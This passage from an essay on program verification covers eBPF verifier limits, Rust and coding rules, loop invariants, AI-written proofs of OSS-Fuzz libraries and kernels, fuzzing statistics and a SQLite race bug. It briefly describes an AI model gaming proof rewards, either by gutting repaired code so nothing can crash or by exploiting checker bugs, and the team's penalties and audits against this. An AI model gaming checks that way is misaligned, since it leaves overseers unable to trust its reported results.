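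False rejections can cause outages. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a flaw in which the verifier could determine from a number's bits that it was exactly 15 and still explore a branch that runs only if the number is at most 10. It could then reject the program for an error on that impossible path. In one incident, a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid networking programs, and a whole cluster of machines lost its connections. The paper's fix detects such contradictions and adds about 1.5% to the checking time.

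Another remedy is to let programmers attach a proof when the verifier can't show that a program is safe. A solver outside the kernel finds the proof, and the kernel only checks it. For the 800-byte program, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. But safety depends on the proof checker being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier checker, some of which made it accept forged proofs for unsafe programs, so they wrote a new checker and proved it correct.

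A program that passes the verifier can still be wrong. The verifier checks that a network filter can't crash the kernel, but not that it blocks the right traffic. The verifier also has bugs, and AI systems have found some of them.

### Restricted languages and coding rules

A type system does a similar job while the programmer is still writing. Rust protects against memory errors partly by requiring that while one part of a program can change a value, no other part may read or change it.

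The rule also excludes some safe code. Suppose a function holds mutable references to items i and j of the same list. This is harmless if i and j differ, but the compiler doesn't determine whether they do, so it rejects the code. The programmer has to use a library function that safely splits the list, or mark the code as unsafe and take responsibility for it.

Safe Rust still allows other bugs. Using an index outside a list stops the program instead of corrupting memory, and two threads that each wait for the other's lock will wait forever. Jia and colleagues' Rex, which replaces the eBPF verifier with safe Rust, therefore adds runtime checks, including a timer that stops programs that take too long. This design requires the kernel to trust the Rust compiler.

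Coding rules can restrict a language that has no such protection. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical C code. They require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can easily confirm, and they ban recursion and requests for new memory after the program starts. Much of this is also true of the Airbus code.

These rules limit the programmer's flexibility. To write the Collatz loop under them, the programmer has to choose a limit, perhaps 1,000 steps, and decide what the program should do with a number that hasn't reached 1 by then. The program also has to reserve enough memory for the worst case at the start.

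In return, every run ends, but a bounded loop can still do unpredictable work. The earlier program B is wrong only if another program stops at exactly step n. With an upper limit on n, B can satisfy Holzmann's rules and Rust's compiler. A sound analysis will probably warn that B might return 0, and to check whether the alarm is false, somebody would still have to work out whether the other program stops within the limit.

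## Proofs that a program has no bugs, and AI systems that write them

A static analyser such as Astrée looks only for the kinds of invariant its developers programmed into it, including intervals, octagons and ellipses. Someone writing a proof can use any invariant they can think of. A proof can therefore establish properties that no general-purpose analyser checks, for instance that a function multiplies correctly, but somebody has to find the invariant.

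### Three checks

The following function multiplies two whole numbers by doubling, halving and adding:

```
def times(a, b):
    x, y, total = a, b, 0
    while y > 0:
        if y % 2 == 1:
            total = total + x
        x = 2*x
        y = y // 2
    return total
```

The specification is that `times(a, b)` returns a × b whenever b is 0 or more. Here is what happens when a is 13 and b is 11:

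| After round | x | y | total | total + x × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 143 |
| 1 | 26 | 5 | 13 | 143 |
| 2 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 143 |
| 3 | 104 | 1 | 39 | 143 |
| 4 | 208 | 0 | 143 | 143 |

The last column never changes, which suggests the invariant that total + x × y equals a × b and y is at least 0. Three checks turn this observation about one run into a proof about all runs.

1. The invariant is true at the start. There, total is 0, x is a and y is b, so the sum is a × b.
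2. Each round keeps it true. If y is odd, call it 2k + 1. The round adds x to the total, doubles x and replaces y with k, so the new sum is total + x + 2xk. This equals total + x(2k + 1), the old sum. If y is even, call it 2k. The total stays the same and the new sum is total + 2x × k, which again equals the old one.
3. The invariant is enough for the goal. The loop ends when y is no longer above 0. Since y is at least 0, it must be exactly 0, so the total equals a × b.

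By induction, the invariant holds after any number of rounds, so a few lines of algebra cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. Proving that the loop ends needs a separate argument. Halving a positive whole number and rounding down always makes it smaller, so y eventually reaches 0.

The checks also show where the specification stops applying. If b is −2, the first check fails because y starts below 0. With that b, the function returns 0 whatever a is.

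Finding the invariant is harder than checking it, because a statement can be true in every run and still fail the second check. For example, when a is at least 0, the total never exceeds a × b. But this statement also allows a state where the total is 143, x is 208 and y is 1, and the next round would then raise the total to 351. The program never reaches that state, but proving this requires a stronger statement that excludes it. The invariant does so because 143 + 208 × 1 is not 143.

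### Why an unreliable prover is good enough

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program that has one and correctly report when a program has none. Every program that never crashes has an invariant that rules out crashes, because "the program is in one of the states it can reach" is always such an invariant. A program that can crash has none. The algorithm would therefore decide whether any given program can crash, which is impossible by the halting theorem. The reachable-states invariant is useless in practice, because checking whether those states include a crash is the original problem. A useful invariant has to be simple enough for the three checks to be feasible.

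Checking a finished formal proof requires no insight, because each step is small enough for a program to compare with a fixed list of rules. One step might rewrite x + 2xk as x(2k + 1). The best-known checkers are Lean and Rocq, formerly called Coq. Rocq confirmed the busy beaver proof. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, but Langley (2026) warns in *We have proof automation now* that complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory.

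This division of labour suits language models, which often produce plausible nonsense. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If a model wrote a correct proof only once in 100 attempts on average, 500 independent attempts with a proof checker would yield an accepted proof more than 99% of the time. A code reviewer that was right this rarely would be useless, because nobody could pick out its few good answers.

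In early 2026 AI provers could do only part of this work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes proofs about cryptographic code written in Rust. The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems that bound the result of one function, mainly by splitting the code into its branches and doing simple arithmetic on each. Klaus and colleagues still had to find the loop invariants by hand. They tested few theorems and expected the division of work between people and AI to shift. By the summer, engineers at Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, were reporting that language models could often supply invariants for loops and concurrent threads.

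### The cost before AI and after

The standard example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the smallest core of an operating system) whose first full proof dates from 2009. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Langley cites the project's own review, which found more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. Langley also describes a common frustration among people who write proofs, which is spending many hours on a statement before discovering that it is false.

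Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a comparable project with AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Their main theorem covers the whole machine. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. This holds however the processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts.

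The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, or about seven person-months if both researchers worked every day. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the researchers could build on Iris, a proof framework that didn't exist in 2009. They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and wrote prompts containing about three times as much text as their paper. The proofs exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

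### Turning tests into theorems

Somebody still had to write specifications for both kernels. A project by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem avoided this step by reusing existing tests (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 22 October 2026).

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points, short functions that receive a string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzzer calls an entry point with one generated input after another and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem replaced "it hasn't crashed yet" with "it cannot crash", as Lim and colleagues describe:

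1. The team compiles the library and the entry point into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a published instruction set. The compiler inserts checks that turn an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour into a crash instead of silent corruption.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem automatically. The theorem is that for every input below 64 MB the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out the memory.
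3. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker confirms or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that.

The last step is easy to cheat on, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised code changes, gave Claude credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and audited every change.

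The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Some of the theorems prove more than the absence of crashes. For example, if an entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and stops with an error when the output differs from the input, then proving that it never fails also proves that the compression loses no data.

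Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Another overflow happens only on a rare kind of input about 20 MB long, which a fuzzer is very unlikely to generate.

Anthropic and Theorem also compared the two methods on seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five, while proof found all seven. Part of this result follows from logic. If a program can crash on an input below 64 MB, no valid proof that it never crashes exists, so a proof attempt can stall but can't wrongly succeed. In the experiment, the attempts also revealed the bugs. But seven bugs are a small sample, and whoever plants bugs can choose ones that random testing handles badly.

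The theorems hold provided that each program has a single thread, contains all its library code in one file, runs within a fixed memory budget and receives less than 64 MB of input. If someone raises the input limit, Claude has to prove the theorem again. The proofs also use many tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. The first improvement Lim and colleagues say the method needs is to use fewer tokens, and the second is to reuse proofs when several programs contain the same code.

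Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code has similar aims. TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026) describes it as generating proofs that compiled code, including security libraries, behaves as intended.

### Overhead and difficulty

One entry point of cJSON, a small library that reads data in the JSON format, has 391 lines of C. Its proof has 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 for each line of C. This length alone doesn't confirm Wolfram's prediction that proofs about programs grow without limit. A proof can be long because its author writes out every detail or because the program is hard to understand, and only the second reason has to do with irreducibility.

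Most of the proofs' length appears to be overhead. They are about machine instructions, and one line of C can compile to many instructions. The compiled program also contains the inserted safety checks and the standard-library code that cJSON uses. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines for 8,725 instructions, or about 180 per instruction, and covers several processor cores, interrupts and power failures. Nobody has to read these lines, so neither Claude nor its users had much reason to shorten them.

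Formal proofs in mathematics can be just as long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for a theorem whose first proof was 129 pages long. That is about 100,000 lines per page, partly because the printed proof could cite earlier results that a formal proof has to include.

We can separate difficulty from overhead by comparing programs of the same size, because overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of instructions, while difficulty can rise steeply even among tiny programs. The Turing machine Skelet #17 has ten table entries, and its proof took almost 7,000 lines. Antihydra is hardly bigger, and nobody has a proof for it.

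Wolfram is right in the worst case, because no formula can limit in advance how long a proof may have to be. But this concerns the hardest programs of each size, and the libraries in the study are mostly ordinary code. For cJSON, a proof of 630,000 lines covers every input below 64 MB, and the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

The study doesn't establish how often difficulty prevents a proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also published the specifications of some targets that Claude couldn't prove. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a program is hard in Wolfram's sense, contains bugs that nobody has found, or would just have cost too much to prove correct.

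### Finding bugs by trying to prove there are none

Claude found bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries, but a model might have been able to find them just by reading the code. Category Labs tested this possibility on bugs its engineers already knew about in Monad.

Monad is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. To save time, the computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept Alice's transaction, they therefore know only her balance from a few blocks earlier, and she may have spent the money since. To deal with this, Monad reserves 10 coins of each balance for fees. The specification is that anyone whose transaction the network accepts can pay the fee when the transaction is carried out. A violation can halt the whole chain.

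An early design checked only whether the sender of a transaction had kept the reserve. But Bob's transaction could trigger a program acting for Alice that emptied her account, leaving her unable to pay for her next transaction. An engineer found this bug in 2025 while trying to prove the specification by hand in Rocq. In June 2026 Category Labs gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8 for review. The model missed this bug but found another that the engineers considered perhaps subtler.

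A later design let users change the size of their reserve, and it accepted some transactions that couldn't be paid for. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw when it reviewed the document but found it when it attempted a Rocq proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first reported only bugs that didn't exist, but found the real one after reading an old proof of a different design. GPT-5.4 and the newer Opus 4.8 found it in an ordinary review.

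The clearest case was a bug in the C++ code. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks whether those balances were good enough. The developers had just changed this process, and the new code for the reserve didn't account for the change. One computer on a test network crashed as a result. Proving the design correct couldn't have caught the bug, because the code departed from the design.

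Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug in repeated reviews of the code. Then the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a sketch of a proof, and it produced a false one. When they asked for a counterexample to the specification, it found the bug.

The precise specification seems to have mattered more than the proof. Category Labs says that models sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, but often find a counterexample quickly when asked for one. Its engineers now write the specification, ask the models for counterexamples, repair the design, ask again, and only then attempt a proof. They admit that they have run too few trials for firm conclusions, and that newer models may have been trained on discussions of some of the bugs.

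A model can also propose the specification. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (Erdem, 2026) tests this on etcd, a database that programs on different computers use to coordinate their work. A program can hold a lease in etcd, for instance to show that it is in charge, and must keep renewing it. Each change to the database raises a revision number. Erdem's tool gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code and records of four runs, but no properties to check. In each run, the program received confirmation from revision 3 that its lease was over, then read an older message from revision 2 saying that the lease was still good.

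The model described the system in TLA+ and added its own invariant, that once a lease is over, the program can't read a message older than the current revision. A model checker then searched the described states and found a violation after six steps. The whole process cost about 30 cents. The violation matches a still-open bug report filed in April 2026, after the model's training data ended.

The result is less striking than it looks, because Erdem had written the test program to reproduce the reported bug. The records already showed the revision number going backwards, and the description had to allow every recorded run, so the checker was almost certain to find a violation once the model had written an invariant forbidding this. The model's useful step was to recognise that the messages should not go backwards. It still proposed this rule when Erdem replaced the event names with meaningless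 labels and asked a neutral question. Erdem calls the backward movement a textbook warning sign that a careful person would also catch, and says that one case does not establish a track record.

### Where the guarantee ends

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but the theorem may be too weak. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

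Lim and colleagues show how this can happen with theorems made from fuzz tests. Their example is a library that lets a program read a stream of data in pieces. The read function should check each request against the number of bytes left in the stream, but it mistakenly checks against the length of the whole stream. On a stream of 64 bytes, a program that reads 40 bytes twice makes the library read up to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A single read is always safe, so the theorem made from this test is true and its proof is correct, but the library has a memory bug that an ordinary user could trigger.

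Their remedy is a test that interprets its input as a sequence of calls, in any order that the library's rules allow. A proof that this test never crashes covers every program that uses the library properly. They have written such tests for 29 libraries with the help of AI agents and checked them by hand. Proving that these tests never crash is harder, because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next and the sequence can be any length.

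The same caution applies when a company announces that it has verified a product. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to formally verify the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the work established strong properties for only certain parts of the system.

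Proofs about compiled code also rely on a model of the machine. During the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V, which other researchers also use. Their own memory model assumes that other cores see a core's writes in order, but the RISC-V standard allows chips to reorder them. The xv6 theorem covers only what the system may print, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ran xv6 to confirm it does respond.

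Some programs have no specification except their own behaviour. Python, for example, is in practice whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November they had covered 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the only evidence that the translations match CPython is these tests, so a proof might not apply to the real program if the tests missed a rare difference.

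Anthropic's project faced a similar problem when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the differences were known edge cases.

The proof checker is also a program, so it can have bugs too. A 2020 paper on a verified version of Coq's checker reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Such a bug might let the checker accept a proof of a false statement. These bugs have mattered little in practice, because people who write proofs by hand rarely run into them and have no reason to exploit them. An AI system that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof is more likely to find such a bug.

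One protection against a faulty checker is to run two independently written ones and investigate any disagreement. Cai and colleagues, who built the verified proof checker for the eBPF verifier, did this with about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. Whenever the older checker accepted a step that theirs rejected, they read the step by hand. They found five bugs in the older checker this way, two of which they found by no other method. Their own checker never crashed or hung.

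Even a sound checker covers only the code that the theorem mentions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs, set up with Claude's help, of a program with correctness proofs in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs in places that the proofs didn't cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

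## Running the program on many inputs

The test runs that found a bug in Lean's runtime needed only inputs, a program to run on them and a way to notice failures, not a theorem about the runtime. Fuzzing generates the inputs automatically, and Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* that these may be malformed.

### How a fuzzer works

Early fuzzers generated inputs blindly. Most modern ones, including the widely used AFL and LibFuzzer, use feedback from each run to choose later inputs:

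1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, such as small valid files.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for example by replacing, deleting or copying some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the compiled program record which branches the run takes.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as a witness.
5. If the run took a new branch, or took a known one much more often than before, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection.
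6. It returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

The following function has a bug that affects only data starting with "%PDF", the marker at the start of a PDF file:

```
def read(data):
    if data[0] == "%":
        if data[1] == "P":
            if data[2] == "D":
                if data[3] == "F":
                    crash()
```

Guessing a four-character string at random takes about 4.3 billion tries on average if each character has 256 possible values. At a thousand runs a second, that is about 50 days.

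Suppose a fuzzer with feedback starts from "AAAA" and replaces one randomly chosen character each time. One try in 1,024 produces "%AAA". This input takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. With two inputs in the collection, it picks the better one half the time and needs about 2,048 more tries to reach "%PAA". The last two characters take about 3,072 and 4,096 tries. The total is about 10,000 tries, which take about ten seconds.

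Feedback helps here because the program checks one character at a time. If it compared all four in a single step, the fuzzer would get the same feedback for three correct characters as for none, and would again be guessing blindly. Some fuzzers therefore split such comparisons into smaller ones. Another remedy is symbolic execution, which runs the program on unknowns instead of specific values and uses a solver to find an input that reaches a given branch.

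### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a fraction p of possible inputs make a program fail. A random input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so N independent random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For Wolfram's first Turing machine, p is 1/8, and the chance that 100 random inputs all miss the bug is about one in 630,000. If only one input in 2^64 triggers a bug, a computer testing a million random inputs a second for a year has about one chance in 585,000 of finding it. For a 95% chance, it would need about 1.75 million years.

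The formula also lets a tester put an upper bound on p after finding no failures. If p were 3/N or more, the chance of N clean runs would be at most (1 − 3/N)^N, which is just under 5%. After N clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, which is three in a million for a million runs.

As Dijkstra's argument implies, this doesn't show that p is zero. The value of p also depends on how the tester generates inputs. A bug triggered by one random input in a billion may come up every day in normal use, and an attacker who knows such an input can trigger the bug every time.

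The 3/N rule also assumes that p stays the same, but feedback changes it. In the PDF example, the next input has no chance of causing the crash until the fuzzer has found "%PDA" or another input with the first three characters right. The chance then rises to one in 4,096. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that methods designed for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer uses feedback. An engineer who relies on them may stop when the risk is still far above the intended limit, which could take orders of magnitude more testing to reach.

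An alternative is to estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show why the usual estimate is often too high. In their example, most runs follow short paths, but a few follow paths about 1,000 pieces of code long. After 100 runs, one of them on a long path, 1,021 pieces have run exactly once. The usual method divides this by the number of runs and gets 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives three runs and an estimate of 3%. In experiments on eight programs, testers who relied on the older method would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

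### Corners that the sample misses

Code that has already run many times can still contain a bug, so reaching new code is an imperfect measure of risk. A single run covers the one line in the earlier function `share`, but the function fails only when `people` is 0. If `people` is a random 32-bit number, that happens about once in 4.3 billion runs. Fuzzers therefore often try 0 and other special values.

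*Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how Google used a language model to write new entry points for libraries in OSS-Fuzz. Its fuzzers then found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and no existing entry point could have reached it. Another was in a cJSON function that already had a human-written fuzz test. The old tests called the code in only some of the possible ways, so running them for longer might never have exposed these bugs.

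Wolfram warns that the random numbers themselves can have the same effect. A common older type of generator multiplies the last number by a fixed odd number, adds another odd number and keeps the last 32 binary digits, so its results alternate between odd and even. If a tester uses them in pairs as `coins` and `people`, one is always odd and the other even. A bug that occurs only when both are odd affects a quarter of all possible pairs. By the formula, 100 random tests would almost certainly find it, but tests using these pairs never would, however many were run.

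Even perfectly random inputs will probably miss a bug that is rare enough, and, as program B showed, a bug can be arbitrarily rare. Wolfram says that in his experiments with simple programs, unexpected behavior sometimes appears after thousands of cases and sometimes after trillions. One cellular automaton behaves in only a few ways for most starting patterns, but pattern 97,439 produces behavior that he says nobody would have guessed. Real software has rare cases too. While writing proofs, Claude found an overflow that requires an unusual input of about 20 MB.

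### The rising cost of the next bug

The first bugs in software that nobody has fuzzed take little processor time to find. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs, found by running two fuzzers for three days each on 30 processors, which is less than an hour of processor time per bug.

Later bugs take much more computing time to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran LibFuzzer four times for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz. They also ran it twenty times for six hours on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability, and ran AFL for 96 hours on five other programs and for 90 days on a sixth. To simulate more machines, they divided the time taken to find each bug by the number of machines. For example, if one machine found a bug after 80 minutes, they assumed that eight machines would find it in ten.

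In one study, using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in 25 programs from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But within a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added only about as many new vulnerabilities as the previous doubling.

A simple model explains both results. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a program's first bug, one in 2,000 triggers its second, one in 4,000 triggers its third, and so on. After N inputs, the fuzzer has probably found most of the bugs that more than one input in N triggers, so doubling N adds about one bug. Finding the old bugs again takes about the same number of inputs as before, so twice as many machines find them in about half the time.

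The pattern depends on the program having many bugs of very different rarity. If only one bug were left, doubling the number of machines would roughly double the chance of finding it, as long as that chance was small. Böhme and Falk's data fit the case of many bugs, but a tester who has stopped finding bugs can't tell how many are left.

Böhme and Falk illustrate what this means for security with a company that finds nothing on 25,000 machines, then finds five new critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. After the company fixes those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find about five more. With 5 million machines, the attacker should find about 0.75 of a bug on average, because a doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. (Böhme and Falk give 15% as the chance of finding one, which seems to leave out the factor of five.)

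These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every machine can use the others' discoveries immediately. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that used feedback but didn't share their inputs did little better than 32 blind ones.

The law describes one fuzzer working on one unchanging program. If people use different methods, returns may fall more slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as falling by a power of time. The exponent was between 2 and 4 for blind fuzzing by mutation but only about 0.4 for all the people in a bug bounty programme combined. Doubling the time cuts the rate by three quarters with an exponent of 2, but by only about one quarter with an exponent of 0.4. The practitioners Böhme and Falk consulted also said that a better fuzzer would help more than extra machines, since it can make the same bug much easier to reach.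 In the PDF example, feedback reduced the work by a factor of about 400,000.

Returns also diminish more slowly when the program keeps changing. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Shirai, Nourry and colleagues studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The figure fell below 5% by the 26th session, but then stayed around 2.2% through thousands of sessions. Böhme and Falk's law, fitted to the second session, predicts about 1.1% for the 26th session and 0.03% for the thousandth.

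New code probably explains much of the difference. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs discovered by fuzzing. In their own data, the share of code covered had risen or fallen in 80% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 39% of those that didn't. They suggest that falls in coverage reflect large additions to the code. Continuous fuzzing therefore remains useful, though it can take many sessions to find a vulnerability. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of allocating sessions and found that a simple baseline needed about 172 per vulnerability, while the most efficient strategy needed about 92.

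### Simple triggers

The available evidence suggests that most failures have simple causes, which would make rare bugs matter less. In 2004 Richard Kuhn of NIST, the US standards institute, and two colleagues compared failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. For example, one ventilator could fail when two conditions held, an altitude setting of 0 metres and an air flow below 2.2 litres a minute.

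A single condition was enough to trigger 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the system. Two or fewer were enough for 70% to 97%, and three or fewer for 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six.

Testing is far easier when failures depend on only a few conditions and each condition has few possible values. A machine with 34 on–off switches has about 17 billion settings, but 33 well-chosen tests can cover every setting of every group of three switches. Random testing also works well. If a failure occurs whenever three particular switches are in certain positions, one in eight settings triggers it, so 35 random tests will find it with about 99% probability.

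But a failure that needs few conditions can still be unlikely. The bug in `share` needs only one, that `people` is 0, and a random 32-bit number is almost never 0. The reports are also a biased sample, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that needed ten conditions would be less likely to appear in them.

The behavior of a program with several threads can also depend on the order in which the threads take their steps. Two threads with 500 steps each can interleave in about 10^299 ways. In 2008 Shan Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. They found that 96% involved no more than two threads, and that 92% were guaranteed to cause a failure if at most four memory accesses happened in a particular order.

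An ordinary test may still miss these bugs, because the operating system tends to switch threads at similar points each time. A tester can instead control the schedule. In 2010 Sebastian Burckhardt and colleagues published a method that gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can continue. At a few randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a low priority. If a program has n threads and k steps, and d requirements about the order of steps are enough to cause the bug, each run finds the bug with probability at least 1/(n × k^(d − 1)). For two threads, 1,000 steps and two requirements, this minimum is one in 2,000. At that rate, 6,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of finding the bug.

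### The SQLite bug

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside browsers, phones and many other products. In March 2026 one of its developers found a bug that could corrupt a database and had probably been there since July 2010. The bug occurs in a mode where SQLite first writes changes to a separate log, which an operation called a checkpoint later copies into the main database. Once a checkpoint has copied everything, the next writer starts again at the beginning of the log.

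SQLite counts the log pages that checkpoints have already dealt with so that it knows what remains to be copied. Manino and Carretero (2026), in *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, wrote a simplified model of this process and searched it with a model checker. The checker found a sequence of 20 states in which a page is lost. The table lists the main events.

| Event | Log | Count of copied pages | Database |
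|---|---|---|---|
| A writer adds pages 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 0 | empty |
| The first checkpoint copies them | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A second checkpoint starts and notes that the log has two pages | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A writer restarts the log with page 3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| The second checkpoint copies page 3 and sets the count to two | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A writer adds page 4 | 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A writer finds that the count equals the log's length, so it restarts the log with page 5 | 5 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
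| The next checkpoint copies page 5 | 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

Page 4 is lost. The second checkpoint set the count from an outdated record of the log's length, so SQLite treated a page as safe although no checkpoint had copied it. The restart has to fall between two particular steps of the checkpoint, and that window is very narrow. In the sequence that SQLite's developers describe, a later checkpoint skips pages it should have copied, for the same reason.

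The developers could never reproduce the failure by running SQLite normally. They had to add a test hook that triggers a write at exactly the right moment during a checkpoint. They estimate that in real use the bug is no more common than solid-state drive failures or errors from cosmic rays. But with so many users, a rare failure can still happen to somebody. Tailscale, a networking company, had six months of unreliable service before SQLite's developers traced the cause with new logging tools.

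After the bug became public, Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, tried its service on the last faulty version of SQLite. An employee had Claude write a simple test that ran writes and checkpoints at the same time and checked general rules, such as that no committed write disappears. The first run caught the bug in 15 minutes, and the same test found nothing in the fixed version. The employee knew which part of SQLite to test, and the company's post doesn't explain how the service chooses the order of events. Still, writing the test didn't require knowing the bug's timing, and checking general rules was enough to detect it.

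Manino and Carretero also knew about the bug before they built their model. The model's advantage is that it doesn't depend on timing, so a model checker explores a rare order of events as readily as a common one, as long as the model includes it. The repair adds one check. SQLite changes an identifying number whenever a writer restarts the log, and a checkpoint now does nothing if that number has changed since the checkpoint began. With this check in the model, the model checker found no failure.

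### Triggers that nobody knows how to calculate

Some failures occur only under a simple condition that testers are unlikely to meet by luck or calculation. For example, a program might delete a file if the SHA-256 fingerprint of its input equals one fixed value. SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic hash function that turns data of any length into a fingerprint of 256 binary digits. Its designers intend that anyone can compute the fingerprint quickly but nobody can work back from a fingerprint to data that produces it.

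If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance that a random input triggers the deletion is one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77. Feedback doesn't help, because changing one character of the input changes the whole fingerprint unpredictably. Even if the program compared the fingerprint piece by piece, an input that matched the first piece would be no better a starting point than any other. Symbolic execution can reduce the problem to a formula, but the solver would then have to invert the hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

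This difficulty is an assumption. Nobody has proved that any function is easy to compute and hard to invert in the general sense that cryptographers use, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. Confidence in SHA-256 rests on years of failed attempts to break it, and such confidence can be misplaced. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found pairs of different inputs with the same fingerprint under MD5, an older hash function that many programs relied on.

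Someone reading the code, however, can see that a branch deletes a file. A report of which code the tests reached would also list that branch as never run. The reader can't give an input that triggers the branch, and may not be able to prove that one exists, but can still remove the branch. The program's author may know such an input, having chosen it in secret and then copied its fingerprint into the code.

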